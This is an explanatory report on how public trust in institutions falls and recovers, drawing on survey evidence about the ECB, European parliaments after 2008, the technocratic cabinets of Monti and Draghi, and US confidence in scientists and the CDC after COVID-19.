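The ECB had public trust before it had done much to earn it. Ehrmann and colleagues note that this trust was relatively high from the start, especially compared with trust in national institutions other than central banks. Some of it may have come from the reputation of older central banks such as the Bundesbank, and some from the standing of the EU.

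There is good evidence that people's views of the Bank and the EU are closely connected. In Rehm and Ulrich's data, trust in the ECB correlated at 0.70 with trust in the Commission and 0.67 with trust in the Parliament, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same answer about both. Once they took trust in the Commission and Parliament into account, the state of the economy did not help them predict trust in the ECB.

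The EU's standing also helps to explain differences in trust between countries that the economy cannot. In spring 2026, 33% of Portuguese and 34% of Spaniards thought their national economy was in a good state, but 80% of Portuguese trusted the ECB, compared with 44% of Spaniards. Only 22% of Finns thought the same of their economy, yet 79% trusted the ECB. Trust in the Commission followed the same pattern, at 76% in Portugal, 68% in Finland and 45% in Spain.

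Changes in trust in the ECB were also correlated with changes in trust in the Commission, at about 0.7 across the 21 euro countries between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In France, trust in the Bank rose by 9 points and trust in the Commission by 6. Some of this correlation comes from sampling, because the same people answer both questions, and a sample that happens to include more trusting people will raise both figures.

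Euronews (2025) reported that trust in the EU itself had recovered to 52%, its highest level since 2007. It had risen further by the following spring, and Pagnoncelli (2026) argues in *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection* that people were looking to the EU for stability in the face of war and rising prices. If so, the ECB may have gained trust from events that had little to do with its decisions.

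These correlations don't prove that the Bank's support comes from support for the EU. A recession could reduce trust in both. Consistent with this, Roth and colleagues found that rising unemployment went with lower trust in national institutions as well. Some people are also more trusting than others of every institution, which would produce a correlation even if trust in the EU had no effect on trust in the Bank.

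The Bank also seems to have some support of its own. Between 2008 and 2012, trust in it fell further than trust in the Commission or the Parliament in all 12 countries that Roth and colleagues studied. If its support had come entirely from support for the EU, trust in all three should have fallen about equally. The Bank can also be more popular than the rest of the EU. In spring 2026 it led the Parliament by 8 points in the Netherlands and 10 in Finland.

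To the extent that the Bank and the EU share a reservoir of support, the Bank's ratings are a poor measure of how much support its decisions lose. Some people angered by a bond purchase or a spending cut may lose trust in the Commission or in the EU in general, and the Bank may lose trust because of decisions that others made.

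## European governments after the financial crisis of 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 and the debt crisis that followed caused one of the largest falls in political trust since surveys began to measure it in Europe. *The recession generation?* (Valgarðsson, 2024) found that six of the steepest falls in trust in parliament were in Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Voters in these countries could remove their governments but not the leaders of the European Central Bank, so their experience helps show whether replacing the people in charge restores trust.

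People had several reasons to lose trust. Unemployment rose, governments cut public services, and corruption scandals emerged in some countries. The International Monetary Fund and the EU also set strict conditions on rescue loans, which left the borrowing governments little room to do what their voters wanted. A growing economy can ease complaints about jobs and services, but it may not satisfy people who object that outsiders made the decisions. In *Trust*, Devine and van der Meer (2026) review the most cited recent research and conclude that fair procedures tend to matter for trust in addition to results.

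### Which countries recovered

*Democracy in crisis?* (Armingeon and Guthmann, 2014) used Eurobarometer data and found that trust in parliament fell significantly between 2007 and 2011. Researchers broadly agree that trust fell in southern Europe but disagree about the rest of the continent. Mariano Torcal used the European Social Survey and found no decline in western and northern Europe between 2002 and 2012. The starting year may explain part of the disagreement, since a series that begins in 2007 measures the fall from just before the crisis.

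Valgarðsson and six colleagues have since compiled a much longer record, which runs to 2019 and shows which of the falls lasted. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* summarises their work. The European Commission provides more recent figures, but they measure trust in the government rather than parliament.

| Country | Trust in parliament over the long run, up to 2019 | Trust in the national government, spring 2026 |
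|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No clear overall decline | 48% |
| Portugal | Declined | 54% |
| Spain | Declined | At least 25%, but more people distrust it |
| Greece | Declined | 21% |
| Iceland | Declined | Not in the survey |

Ireland made the clearest recovery. Trust in its parliament fell steeply in the crisis but showed no overall decline by 2019, so most of the lost trust must have returned within about a decade. Regaining four-fifths of a loss in nine years requires a recovery rate of about 0.16 a year, compared with about 0.09 for trust in the ECB across the euro area.

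Political trust seems to have recovered later in Portugal. Trust in parliament had not returned to its earlier level by 2019, but in spring 2026 Portugal was one of only seven EU countries where more people trusted the government than distrusted it. Economic conditions don't obviously explain this, because most Portuguese were unhappy with the economy.

Trust in Greece has not recovered. Only 21% of Greeks trusted the government and 22% trusted parliament, according to Millet News' *Greeks most distrustful of the European Union, survey finds*. With a recovery rate of 0.2 and no new losses, a country regains about 95% of its lost trust in 13 years. Greek trust should therefore be almost back at its baseline by now, unless it recovers much more slowly or new disappointments keep lowering it. If neither is true, the baseline itself may have fallen to little more than 21%. The low trust would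 also fit a running tally of government performance, since 85% of Greeks still think their economy is in a bad state.

These comparisons depend on which institution the survey asks about. Trust in a government can change quickly when the people in it change. In the Netherlands it rose from 24% to 49% in the six months that included the election of October 2025, and in Czechia it rose by 16 points to 45% as a new prime minister took office. Much of this must be specific support for the new leaders. Valgarðsson preferred to study trust in parliament because answers about "the government" may refer to the politicians currently in office.

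The Dutch and Czech figures also suggest that elections can restore trust faster than waiting does. Voters can replace a government they no longer trust, and its successor starts with new goodwill. Central banks and courts have no equally direct way to start afresh. But elections have not been enough to restore trust in Greece, where voters have changed their government several times since 2008.

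### People who came of age in the crisis

A crisis could lower a country's baseline level of trust by affecting young people more permanently than older ones. Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that adults' trust usually returns to its earlier level after a shock, while trust among people in their late teens and early twenties is more likely to change permanently. If so, long declines in national trust would come mainly from less trusting generations replacing more trusting ones.

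Valgarðsson tested this idea on people born between about 1983 and 1993, who reached adulthood around the time of the crisis. He used Eurobarometer surveys from 1997 to 2022, the linked European Values Study and World Values Survey, and Iceland's national election study, which asks whether politicians are generally trustworthy.

The difficulty is to separate the effects of someone's age, the year of the survey (the *period*) and their year of birth (their *cohort*). Suppose that 20-year-olds in 2010 trusted parliament unusually little. They may have been distrustful because they were young, because 2010 was a bad year, or because they were born in 1990 and the crisis shaped their outlook. Surveying more people does not help, as a simple equation shows:

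trust = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

If we add 1 to both *a* and *c* and subtract 1 from *p*, the predicted level of trust changes by age plus birth year minus survey year. That sum is always zero (ignoring birthdays), so the new equation fits the data exactly as well as the old one, but with different effects for age, birth year and survey year.

Researchers must add an assumption to choose between such equations. Valgarðsson divided people into four age groups (under 25, 25 to 34, 35 to 64, and 65 and over) and assumed that age makes no difference within each group. He let each survey year have its own effect, so that a bad year could lower everyone's trust. He then estimated a smooth curve for birth year and looked for a dip among people born between 1983 and 1993.

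The dip in trust among people who came of age during the crisis appeared in only three of ten combinations of country and survey. Eurobarometer data showed a slight dip in Ireland and Spain. The values surveys suggested one in Italy, but the Eurobarometer data suggested the opposite. In Greece, trust fell steadily from each generation to the next, and the crisis generation did not stand out.

Comparisons made without the statistical model fit the theory somewhat better. In Iceland, people born between 1983 and 1993 trusted politicians less than people born in the 11 years before or the 11 years after. In most of the other countries, the 1983–1993 group trusted parliament about as much as the older group or slightly less, while the youngest group tended to trust it most. But the youngest people in these comparisons were under 20 on average when surveyed, so they may not have had time to become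 disillusioned.

Valgarðsson calls the results inconclusive. His model's assumption about age is a serious weakness because it puts 36-year-olds and 63-year-olds in the same age group. If people become more trusting between those ages, the model will attribute the difference to their birth years.

Even if this effect is real, it would be small in the national figures. People born in 11 particular years make up about a sixth of adults, so if the crisis permanently lowered their trust by 6 points and affected nobody else, average trust would fall by only about 1 point. That is too little to explain what happened in Greece, but the effect would last for decades, while those people remained in the electorate.

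### Satisfaction with democracy and support for it

Trust in a parliament or government may fall without affecting people's belief in democracy itself. If a recession lowered satisfaction with democracy but not support for it, that would favour the reservoir theory, because the deeper attitude would have withstood the bad news. If both fell together, either the reservoir would be draining or the distinction between satisfaction and support would be of little use.

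Survey researchers usually ask people how satisfied they are "with the way democracy works" in their country. Armingeon and Guthmann treated the answers as a sign of support for democracy and found that support for national democracy had declined. This finding does not show that people had turned against democracy, because someone who answers "not at all satisfied" may want her democracy to work better. To measure support for democracy itself, researchers ask whether it is a good system and whether people would prefer an alternative, such as military rule.

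Claassen and Magalhães (2021), in *Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy*, studied satisfaction with democracy and support for it in 91 democracies from 1988 to 2018. They combined data from more than a dozen international survey projects and compared each country only with itself over time. Their model allowed each attitude to influence the other.

Economic growth affected satisfaction but had no clear effect on support for democracy. In a simulation, a 5-percentage-point increase in growth eventually raised satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), but support did not rise significantly at any point. Perceived corruption lowered satisfaction but also had no clear effect on support. Inflation, unemployment and the quality of health care had no clear effect on either.

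The same pattern appears in several individual countries. In Greece and Spain, satisfaction with democracy fell sharply after the recession of 2008 to 2010, but support for democracy did not. Stanford CDDRL's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy* adds that since 2005, satisfaction in both countries has fallen in economic crises and risen in better times, as we would expect of specific support.

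*Government Performance and Democracy* supports this result with an experiment on 22,500 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiment used randomly assigned information to change how participants judged their leaders. People who became less satisfied with their government also became less satisfied with how democracy worked, but they did not become more supportive of non-democratic alternatives.

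Violent crime is the exception. When it rose, satisfaction fell, and support for democracy then fell too. Claassen and Magalhães suggest that violence threatens the social order and so makes some people more sympathetic to authoritarian rule. If they are right, an emergency that makes people fear for their safety may reduce support for democracy more than one that makes them poorer.

The estimates also imply that, if nothing else changes, a one-off shock to satisfaction or support grows by about a third over the first year or two, falls to half its original size after six years, and almost vanishes after ten. This calculation uses the estimates of how each year's level depends on the previous two, and ignores the small effects of satisfaction and support on each other. The pattern looks like a return to a baseline, but the method measures every country against its own average, which makes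 such a return easier to find.

The evidence that support for democracy survived is limited, because most of it comes from ordinary booms and recessions, not from the long discontent that Easton thought could erode loyalty. Claassen and Magalhães also found that satisfaction has a small effect on support, so years of dissatisfaction could still wear support down. Weßels (2015) gave a similar warning about Europe after the debt crisis, and thought democracy there had so far lost ground in practice but not in principle.

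The other reason is that support for democracy differs from loyalty to a particular institution. A Greek who believes in free elections may still think that the parliament in Athens has no right to her obedience. To test the reservoir theory on parliaments, researchers would have to ask the kind of questions Gibson asks about the US Supreme Court, rather than questions about trust. The evidence from the crisis therefore shows that belief in democracy can survive very low trust in democratic institutions, but not that those institutions have their own reservoir of support.

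### Parliaments and police

The crisis added to a decline in political trust that had begun earlier. Valgarðsson and his colleagues compiled 3,377 surveys of more than 5 million people in 143 countries, from 1958 to 2019. Since 1990, trust in parliament has fallen by an average of about 8.4 percentage points across democracies, and trust in government by about 7.3. Over the same period, trust in the police rose by about 12.5 points and trust in the civil service by about 5. Trust in the legal system showed no clear trend.

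The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Another statistical method gives a fall in trust in parliament of about 18 points, from 52.5% to 34.5%. Trust fell in about 36 democracies but rose in six (Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland), and most countries showed no clear trend.

In Iceland, Portugal and Spain, trust in parliament fell over the long run while trust in the police rose. If people had a single stock of trust in the state, the crisis should have lowered both. Across all the countries, trust in parliament, government and political parties moved closely together over time, with correlations of at least 0.81. Trust in the police was almost unrelated to these changes, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.17. The correlations for the civil service and the courts were in between.

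People across the EU still trust the police much more than their national governments. In a survey by Eurofound, an EU research agency, trust averaged 5.9 out of 10 for the police, 5.7 for health-care systems and 3.6 for national governments, Euronews reported in February 2026.

Some people trust all institutions more than other people do, but a scandal that makes them think less of parliament may not change their opinion of the police. Institutions therefore seem to have partly separate reservoirs of support, with more overlap between institutions that have similar roles.

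This is partly good news for unelected bodies, which need not lose support whenever politicians do. It also means a trusted police force or civil service can't do much to restore trust in a failing parliament. Valgarðsson and his colleagues find it worrying that people increasingly trust the institutions that carry out decisions more than the ones they elect, because an autocratic leader could exploit this.

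But the ECB lost a great deal of trust in the same crisis, even though it was also unelected. Perhaps people trust the police and the civil service because they see them as carrying out decisions that others have made. The ECB made highly visible choices about which governments to help and on what terms. If that is why it lost trust, an expert body that takes over political decisions in an emergency may be judged as politicians are, even if the public trusted it beforehand. Greece and Italy gave experts a larger political role in late 2011, when they turned to cabinets led by experts.

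The consequences of losing trust are less clear than the causes. Trust in Hungary's institutions fell dramatically until 2010, when Viktor Orbán returned to power and began to dismantle the country's constitutional order. In the United States, about 24% of Donald Trump's voters in the 2016 Republican primaries said they would never trust the federal government to do what is right, compared with about 9% of John Kasich's. Distrust may have helped Orbán and Trump, but Greek governments have continued to govern despite low trust. Devine and van der Meer conclude from the wider research that the consequences of trust are at best "very conditional". Most of the research they reviewed tried to explain why trust changes, not what happens when it does.

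## Cabinets of experts in Italy and Greece

In November 2011, Italy and Greece each replaced an elected prime minister with an economist who had never stood for election, and Italy appointed another economist in 2021. Political scientists call such leaders *technocrats*, people who belong to no party and hold office because of their expertise.

Unpopular decisions by technocrats could damage the technocrats' own standing, the parties that back them, or support for the political system. Mario Monti, who governed Italy from 2011 to 2013, lost most of his popularity. The parties that backed him and his Greek counterpart also lost a lot of support, but they might have lost it anyway. There is little sign of lasting damage to support for the political system.

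### How they took office

Monti, a former European commissioner, succeeded Silvio Berlusconi when Italy had to pay 5.19 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years. Culpepper (2014), in *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy*, stresses that Monti's cabinet included no politicians. The main parties of left and right supported the cabinet in parliament, and only the Northern League opposed it. Parliament still had to pass Monti's laws and could remove him at any time.

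In December 2011 Monti introduced Save Italy, an austerity plan that OFCE, a French economic research institute, put at €63 billion over three years. It raised fuel tax by 25%, brought back a tax on people's main homes, made women in private-sector jobs retire later, and stopped pensions above €1,400 a month from rising with inflation. Earlier Italian technocrats had negotiated pension reform with the trade unions, but Monti only told them what the government had decided.

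In Greece, by contrast, Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the European Central Bank, led a cabinet drawn mostly from the two largest parties, PASOK on the centre-left and New Democracy on the centre-right. According to Culpepper, 12 of the 18 ministers had been PASOK ministers in the previous government. The cabinet was closer to a coalition of rival parties under a neutral chairman than to rule by experts. In February 2012 it won parliament's approval for a second rescue loan, whose conditions included a 22% cut in the minimum wage.

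Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, became Italy's prime minister in February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2023), in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, count 7 technocrats and 15 party politicians among his ministers. Parties from the left to the radical right backed him, and together they held about four-fifths of the seats in parliament. Draghi also had far more money to spend than Monti because of Italy's pandemic recovery plan. One of his more contentious measures was the Green Pass, a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test that Italians eventually needed in order to go to work.

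### The experts' own standing

When Monti's cabinet was only days old, nearly eight in ten Italians favoured it, according to a Demos poll reported by Blitz Quotidiano. Even among voters for the Northern League and the Five Star Movement, a new party that attacked the whole political establishment, the figure was just under 60%. People had had no time to become loyal to the cabinet, so this was mostly specific support, along with relief that Berlusconi had gone.

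Monti's popularity did not last. The polling firm SWG put his approval at 71% when he took office. Culpepper reports that it fell 16 points between November and December, the month of the Save Italy decree. By mid-June 2012 SWG put it at 33%, and IOL attributed the decline to higher taxes, an unpopular labour reform and the recession.

Monti's support then stopped falling. SWG put it at 36% in November (RTÉ, 2012) and 35% when he announced his resignation in December (FIRSTonline). De Lucia's (2012) panel study, *Il giudizio sul governo Monti e la soddisfazione per la democrazia*, even found a recovery. Among the same 1,524 Italians surveyed in April and November 2012, approval of the government rose from 40.6% to 48%. It rose most among people on the right and people who did not place themselves on the left–right scale, the groups that had liked the government least in April. Monti's support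 therefore seems to have dropped quickly to a lower level and stayed near it, instead of falling steadily.

Culpepper argues that Italians accepted Monti's measures because they saw no alternative while Italy was close to losing the ability to borrow, and that Monti's authority weakened once the danger eased. This helps explain Monti's trouble with later reforms. When he tried to make it easier for firms to dismiss workers, 67% of Italians opposed the change, and pressure from unions and the centre-left Democratic Party made him soften it. But Culpepper's argument doesn't explain the drop in December 2011, when the emergency was still acute. People were probably reacting to the taxes and pension cuts themselves.

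Monti's government also made a serious mistake in the area where it claimed to be strongest. Its pension reform meant that some people who had already retired early had no pension. The government first estimated that 65,000 people were affected, but the state's social security agency later put the number at 390,000. Unlike a party government, Monti's had no loyal voters of its own to help it survive such an error.

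Draghi's approval held up much better. La Voce di New York (2022) reports that trust in him ranged between 61% and 74% during 2021. Gallup's *Election Will Test Italians' Cautious Optimism* (2022) puts his approval at 65% in the summer of 2022, the highest Gallup had recorded for an Italian prime minister. Trust in him dipped when the Green Pass was introduced, when inflation rose and when war broke out in Ukraine, according to *Radar* (2022), a weekly digest of Italian opinion. More than a third of Italians still wanted him to stay on after the next election, whereas in November 2012 only 22% had wanted another Monti government and 62% had opposed one.

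Draghi's popularity did not keep him in office. In July 2022 the Five Star Movement, by then part of his coalition, objected to funding for a waste incinerator in a bill to help people cope with rising prices. The coalition fell apart within about a week and Draghi resigned.

### The parties that backed them

The Five Star Movement contested its first Italian general election in February 2013 and won 25% of the vote, after campaigning against both Monti's record and the mainstream parties. The centre-left and centre-right coalitions won about 30% each, and Monti's centrist coalition won 10.6%.

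The Greek parties did worse. In the May 2012 election, PASOK fell from 44% to 13% of the vote and New Democracy from 33% to 19%.

Parties often appoint technocrats so that someone else takes the blame for unpopular policies, according to research cited in *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation* (Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta, 2025). If Italy's parties had this aim in 2011, they failed. *Secondo un sondaggio Ispo nessuna fiducia nei partiti, in caduta anche Napolitano* (Eunews, 2012) describes an ISPO poll from November 2012 in which 89% of Italians had little or very little trust in political parties and 4% had a lot. Far more people approved of Monti than trusted the parties that kept him in power.

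But these parties might have lost just as many votes without a technocrat. PASOK had been cutting spending for a year and a half before Papademos took office. Spain kept ordinary party governments throughout the crisis, and its two main parties still fell from 73% of the vote in 2011 to 51% in 2015.

The Italian election of September 2022 gives mixed evidence that voters again punished parties for backing an expert. Brothers of Italy, the only large party to stay outside Draghi's coalition, won 26%, up from 4% in 2018. The Democratic Party supported Draghi to the end and kept its share of about 19%. Five Star fell from 33% to 15%, but it had already dropped to 17% in the European election of 2019, before Draghi took office. The League (the former Northern League) lost half its share, and many of its voters probably moved to Brothers of Italy.

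Most Italians approved of Draghi, so anger at him is unlikely to have been the main cause. A simpler explanation is that when nearly all the parties govern together, voters who are unhappy about anything have only one large opposition party to turn to. That would be a drawback of grand coalitions, whether or not an expert leads them.

### Support for the political system

The panel study from 2012 also asked about satisfaction with democracy, which moved in the opposite direction from approval of Monti.

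| The same 1,524 Italians | April 2012 | November 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Monti's government | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| Would welcome another Monti government after the election | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| "Not at all" satisfied with how Italian democracy works | 36.8% | 42.5% |
| "Not at all" or "not very" satisfied | 85.1% | 86.6% |

De Lucia sees no contradiction here, because Monti's government was not a party government. People could give the experts credit and still think Italian democracy was working badly, so the experts' popularity did not restore satisfaction with the system. But the study began five months after Monti took office, and it can't show whether he caused the growing dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction also doesn't mean that people had turned against democracy itself.

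Any such comparison has a selection problem, because countries turn to experts when trust is already collapsing. Disapproval of Italy's leadership reached a record 66% in March 2011, eight months before Monti's appointment (Manchin, 2011, *Two-Thirds of Italians Disapprove of Their Leadership*). In a Eurispes (2012) survey carried out a few weeks after he took office, 71.6% of Italians said their trust in institutions had fallen over the past year. Berlusconi had been prime minister for most of that year.

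If trust is falling by 8 points a year and a cabinet of experts slows the fall to 5, the experts will appear to have lowered trust by 5 points a year in a before-and-after comparison, when they actually slowed its fall by 3. The bias can also favour the experts. If trust has reached an unusual low and would have recovered anyway, they will appear to have caused the recovery.

Merler (2019), in *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy*, used Monti's appointment as a natural experiment, an event that divides similar people into groups much as random assignment would. Merler thought the effect could be positive or negative, since citizens have less say under experts but may get better results. According to Vittori and colleagues' summary, satisfaction with democracy and expectations for the economy both rose when Monti took over. This is the best evidence that handing power to experts did not in itself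 offend Italians, but it covers only their first reaction. Other polls suggest that the mood soon changed. According to Blitz Quotidiano, ISPO's index of trust in political institutions, which includes the government, fell from 48.4 to 25.5 after November 2011.

The broadest comparative study, by Angelucci and colleagues, compares turnout in 371 general elections in 20 Western European countries between 1945 and 2022 with the share of ministries technocrats held just before each election. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower after a fully technocratic cabinet than after one with no technocrats. When they compared each country only with itself, the difference was 2.7 points. The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the true effect could be very small. The estimated effect was larger in recent decades.

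Angelucci and colleagues controlled for economic growth, corruption, the conditions attached to rescue loans and the long decline in turnout, but not for how much people trusted the parties beforehand. Voters who had already given up on the parties may have stayed at home whoever was governing. The effect is also too small to explain much of the fall in Italian turnout, which dropped by 9 percentage points between 2018 and 2022, to 63.9% (Taralli 2023, *Politica e istituzioni*). About a third of Draghi's ministers were technocrats, so the estimate would account for roughly 1 of those points.

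Trust in Italian institutions has risen since Monti's time, so any damage his government did has not prevented a recovery. Istat, the national statistics office, asks people each year to rate institutions from 0 to 10. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose from 2.4 to 3.5 for political parties and from 3.5 to 4.7 for parliament (Istat, *Politica e istituzioni*, 2025).

Trust did not fall under Draghi either. Taralli reports that the share of Italians who rated their trust in parliament at least 6 out of 10 rose from 37.1% in 2019 to 38.7% in early 2022, and the equivalent share for parties rose from 18.0% to 20.9%. Gallup found a much larger rise in confidence in the national government, from 22% in 2019 to 41% in 2022, but much of that rise was probably specific support for Draghi.

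### Who wants experts to govern

Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of being governed by experts, so a cabinet of experts need not start with a loss of legitimacy. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) found that attitudes favouring rule by experts were widespread in the nine European democracies they studied. These attitudes overlapped with populist ones but were distinct from them. Both groups tend to distrust parties, but populists want ordinary people's wishes to prevail, while supporters of technocracy want decisions based on knowledge.

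The LSE (2016) reports that in 2015, 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians approved of having experts make political decisions. In Cyprus the share rose from under 30% in 2008 to about 54% in 2015, a period that included a banking collapse and a rescue loan. Some of those who approved may want experts to advise ministers, and others may want experts to replace them.

Angelucci and colleagues cite research which found that technocracy appeals most to people who feel they have little influence over politics and to people with authoritarian values. Wide support for a cabinet of experts may therefore be a sign that the reservoir of support for parties and elected institutions is already low.

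Experts can make policies easier to accept, at least at first. While Draghi was in office, Vittori and colleagues showed 5,003 Italians five proposals and randomly varied whether each came from a technocratic minister or from the leader of a party in the coalition. Average support was 0.5 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale when the proposal came from the technocrat. This effect did not depend on how much people trusted parliament and the parties.

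The effect was larger among people whose politics were most opposed to the proposal, who are also the people whose acquiescence a government most needs. The estimates imply an increase of more than 1.5 points in support for right-wing proposals among people on the far left, and of about 1 point in support for left-wing proposals among people on the far right. But the participants only read about proposals from a popular government, and none of the five proposals threatened most people's income. Two-thirds of Italians opposed Monti's labour reform, even though it came from a cabinet made up entirely of experts.

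### Why Draghi did better than Monti

Draghi could spend money, while Monti had to raise taxes and cut pensions. The economy also helped Draghi. Under Monti, Italian consumer confidence fell in May 2012 to its lowest level since records began in 2001. In Gallup's 2022 survey, 33% of Italians said their standard of living was improving, the most since before the pandemic. The survey's timing may also have helped Draghi, because Gallup did its interviews before news broke that inflation had reached a 37-year high.

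Draghi also differed from Monti in sharing power with the parties. Culpepper thinks Monti's isolation was his main weakness, because he had no parties or unions to persuade people that his measures were necessary. On this view, Draghi did better partly because his ministers included politicians with their own voters.

The Greek case suggests that sharing power with politicians is not enough to preserve support. Papademos's cabinet was full of politicians, and their parties still suffered heavy losses after imposing cuts. With only three cabinets, we can't separate the effects of money, economic conditions and party involvement. But experts can run a country for well over a year and remain popular, as Draghi did, though they can lose support quickly when they make most people poorer, as Monti did.

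## Scientists and health agencies after the COVID-19 emergency

Monti and Draghi governed as prime ministers. Few scientists or health officials held that kind of power during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their advice shaped rules on whether people could go to work, visit relatives or send their children to school. In the United States, they had less public support at the end of the emergency than at the start. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that advised Americans on masks and vaccines, lost far more support than scientists in general and had regained none of it three years later.

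### Before, during and after

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2016 how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Gallup has asked since 2003 how good a job the CDC is doing, and *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) gives the whole series. Research!America's series, *How much confidence do you have in each of the following*, covers public health officials. In the table, "confidence" means a great deal or a fair amount.

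| | 2019 | 2020 | Lowest, 2021–2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in scientists | 86% | 87% | 73% (2023) | 77% (2025) |
| Confidence in scientists among Republicans | 82% | 85% | 61% (2023) | 65% (2025) |
| Confidence in medical scientists | 87% | 89% | 78% (2021) | 79% (2025) |
| Confidence in public health officials | no figure | 73% | 63% (2022) | 71% (2026) |
| CDC doing an excellent or good job | 64% | no figure | 40% (2021) | 26% (2026) |

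Gallup did not ask about the CDC in 2020, when the agency's standing was probably highest. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* quotes the head of KFF, a health research organisation, as saying 85% of Americans trusted the CDC around the start of the pandemic.

Whether confidence in scientists has recovered depends on the baseline. It is 9 points lower than in January 2019 but 1 point higher than in 2016. Confidence rose by 10 points between those dates, so the level just before the pandemic may have been unusually high. Confidence in medical scientists, however, is below its 2016 level, at 79% compared with 84%.

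The CDC's rating had recovered after an earlier emergency. It dropped from 60% to 50% in 2014, when Ebola reached the United States, but was 66% three years later. After COVID-19, it stayed at 40% or 41% in every survey from 2021 to 2024. With a baseline of 64% and a recovery rate of 0.2, it should have recovered to about 52% by 2024.

Many people who did not rate the CDC well still trusted its advice. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) reports that between 74% and 78% of Americans trusted the agency's health recommendations in four polls from 2022 to early 2025. If 77% trusted the advice and 40% rated the agency well, at least 37% trusted the advice without rating the agency well. Similarly, many Americans disapprove of the Supreme Court but think a president must obey it. However, people may trust the CDC's advice simply because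 they think it is correct.

Poll results still depend heavily on the wording of the question. In autumn 2026, Gallup's figure was 26%, but *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) found that 47% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the CDC and 39% an unfavourable one. Gallup offers "only fair" as an answer, which doesn't count as a good rating.

### Party and the general decline

In Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021), the CDC's rating fell more between 2019 and 2021 than any other agency's, though most of the others also fell.

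| Change in good ratings, 2019 to 2021 | CDC | Average of 12 other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −57 points | about −22 |
| Independents | −28 | about −13 |
| Democrats | +11 | about +8 |
| Everyone | −24 | −9 |

About 9 of the 24 points may therefore reflect a general fall in the standing of federal agencies, which would leave about 15 specific to the CDC. Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president between the two surveys, and the second survey took place just after the chaotic American withdrawal from Afghanistan.

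Partisan sorting explains only part of the CDC's loss. Democrats' gain offset only about a fifth of Republicans' loss, and independents, who had no partisan stake in the presidency, also turned against the agency.

Nearly all of the fall in confidence in scientists was among Republicans. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell by 20 points between April 2020 and October 2025, while the share of Democrats stayed between 86% and 91%. Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 46% of adults, so their drop accounts for about nine points of the ten-point national decline.

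The change of president can't explain all of this, because Republicans' confidence in scientists had already fallen from 85% to 77% by November 2020, while Trump was still in office. It had dropped to 63% by December 2021 and has hardly changed since.

The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in scientists rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, then fell back to 43% within about a year. Among Republicans, it fell from 27% in January 2019 to 13% in December 2021 and was still 13% in 2025. The Democratic decline is consistent with confidence returning to a baseline after a temporary rise, but the lasting Republican decline is not.

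Confidence in scientists also fell only slightly more than confidence in other groups. From April 2020 to October 2025 it fell by 10 points, compared with an average of 8 for seven other groups. The declines were 13 points for school principals, 12 for business leaders, 8 each for police officers and elected officials, 7 each for the military and religious leaders, and 1 for journalists. *The surprising truth about trust in science* likewise treats the drop in Americans' confidence in science as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions.

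Subtracting the average may understate how much the pandemic hurt scientists, because it probably hurt some of the other groups too. Principals, for example, lost the most, and they had to run schools through closures and mask rules.

### New leadership at the CDC

Any measurement after 2024 reflects both the pandemic and a new administration. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and replaced much of the CDC's leadership. By January 2026 the government recommended vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, down from 17.

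Good ratings of the CDC fell from 40% in 2024 to 26% in 2026, and this time Democrats accounted for the fall. Good ratings fell from 65% to 20% among Democrats and rose from 19% to 32% among Republicans. Trust in the agency's recommendations had held up fairly well during the pandemic years, but it fell from 77% to 50% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Among Democrats it fell from 92% to 34%.

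This reversal fits partisan sorting in that the party whose side runs the agency now likes it better. But Republicans had regained only 16 of the 54 points they lost between 2019 and 2021, even though a health secretary from their own side was undoing policies that many of them disliked. Much of their loss must have come from something more lasting than dislike of a Democratic administration. Democrats' ratings are also evidence against simple sorting, since about six in ten of them rated the CDC well in 2019, when Trump was also president.

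Kennedy predicted that the shorter vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among the half of Americans who had heard about the change, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more (KFF, 2026). People often misjudge what changed their minds, but the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC for vaccine information did fall, from 64% in September 2025 to 55% in January 2026.

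The CDC's ratings after 2024 reflect more than views about health. Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports record lows for trust in the federal government's handling of both domestic and international problems, and for trust in each of its three branches. In *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*, he finds that ratings of most cabinet departments also fell. The cleanest estimate of how much the pandemic damaged the CDC's standing is therefore the change in its ratings from 2019 to 2024, before these declines.

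### Surveys that followed the same people

Gallup's and Pew's figures come from repeated cross-sections, so the people who identify as Republican may differ from one survey to the next. The best panel studies from the pandemic are European and measured attitudes toward political institutions rather than scientists.

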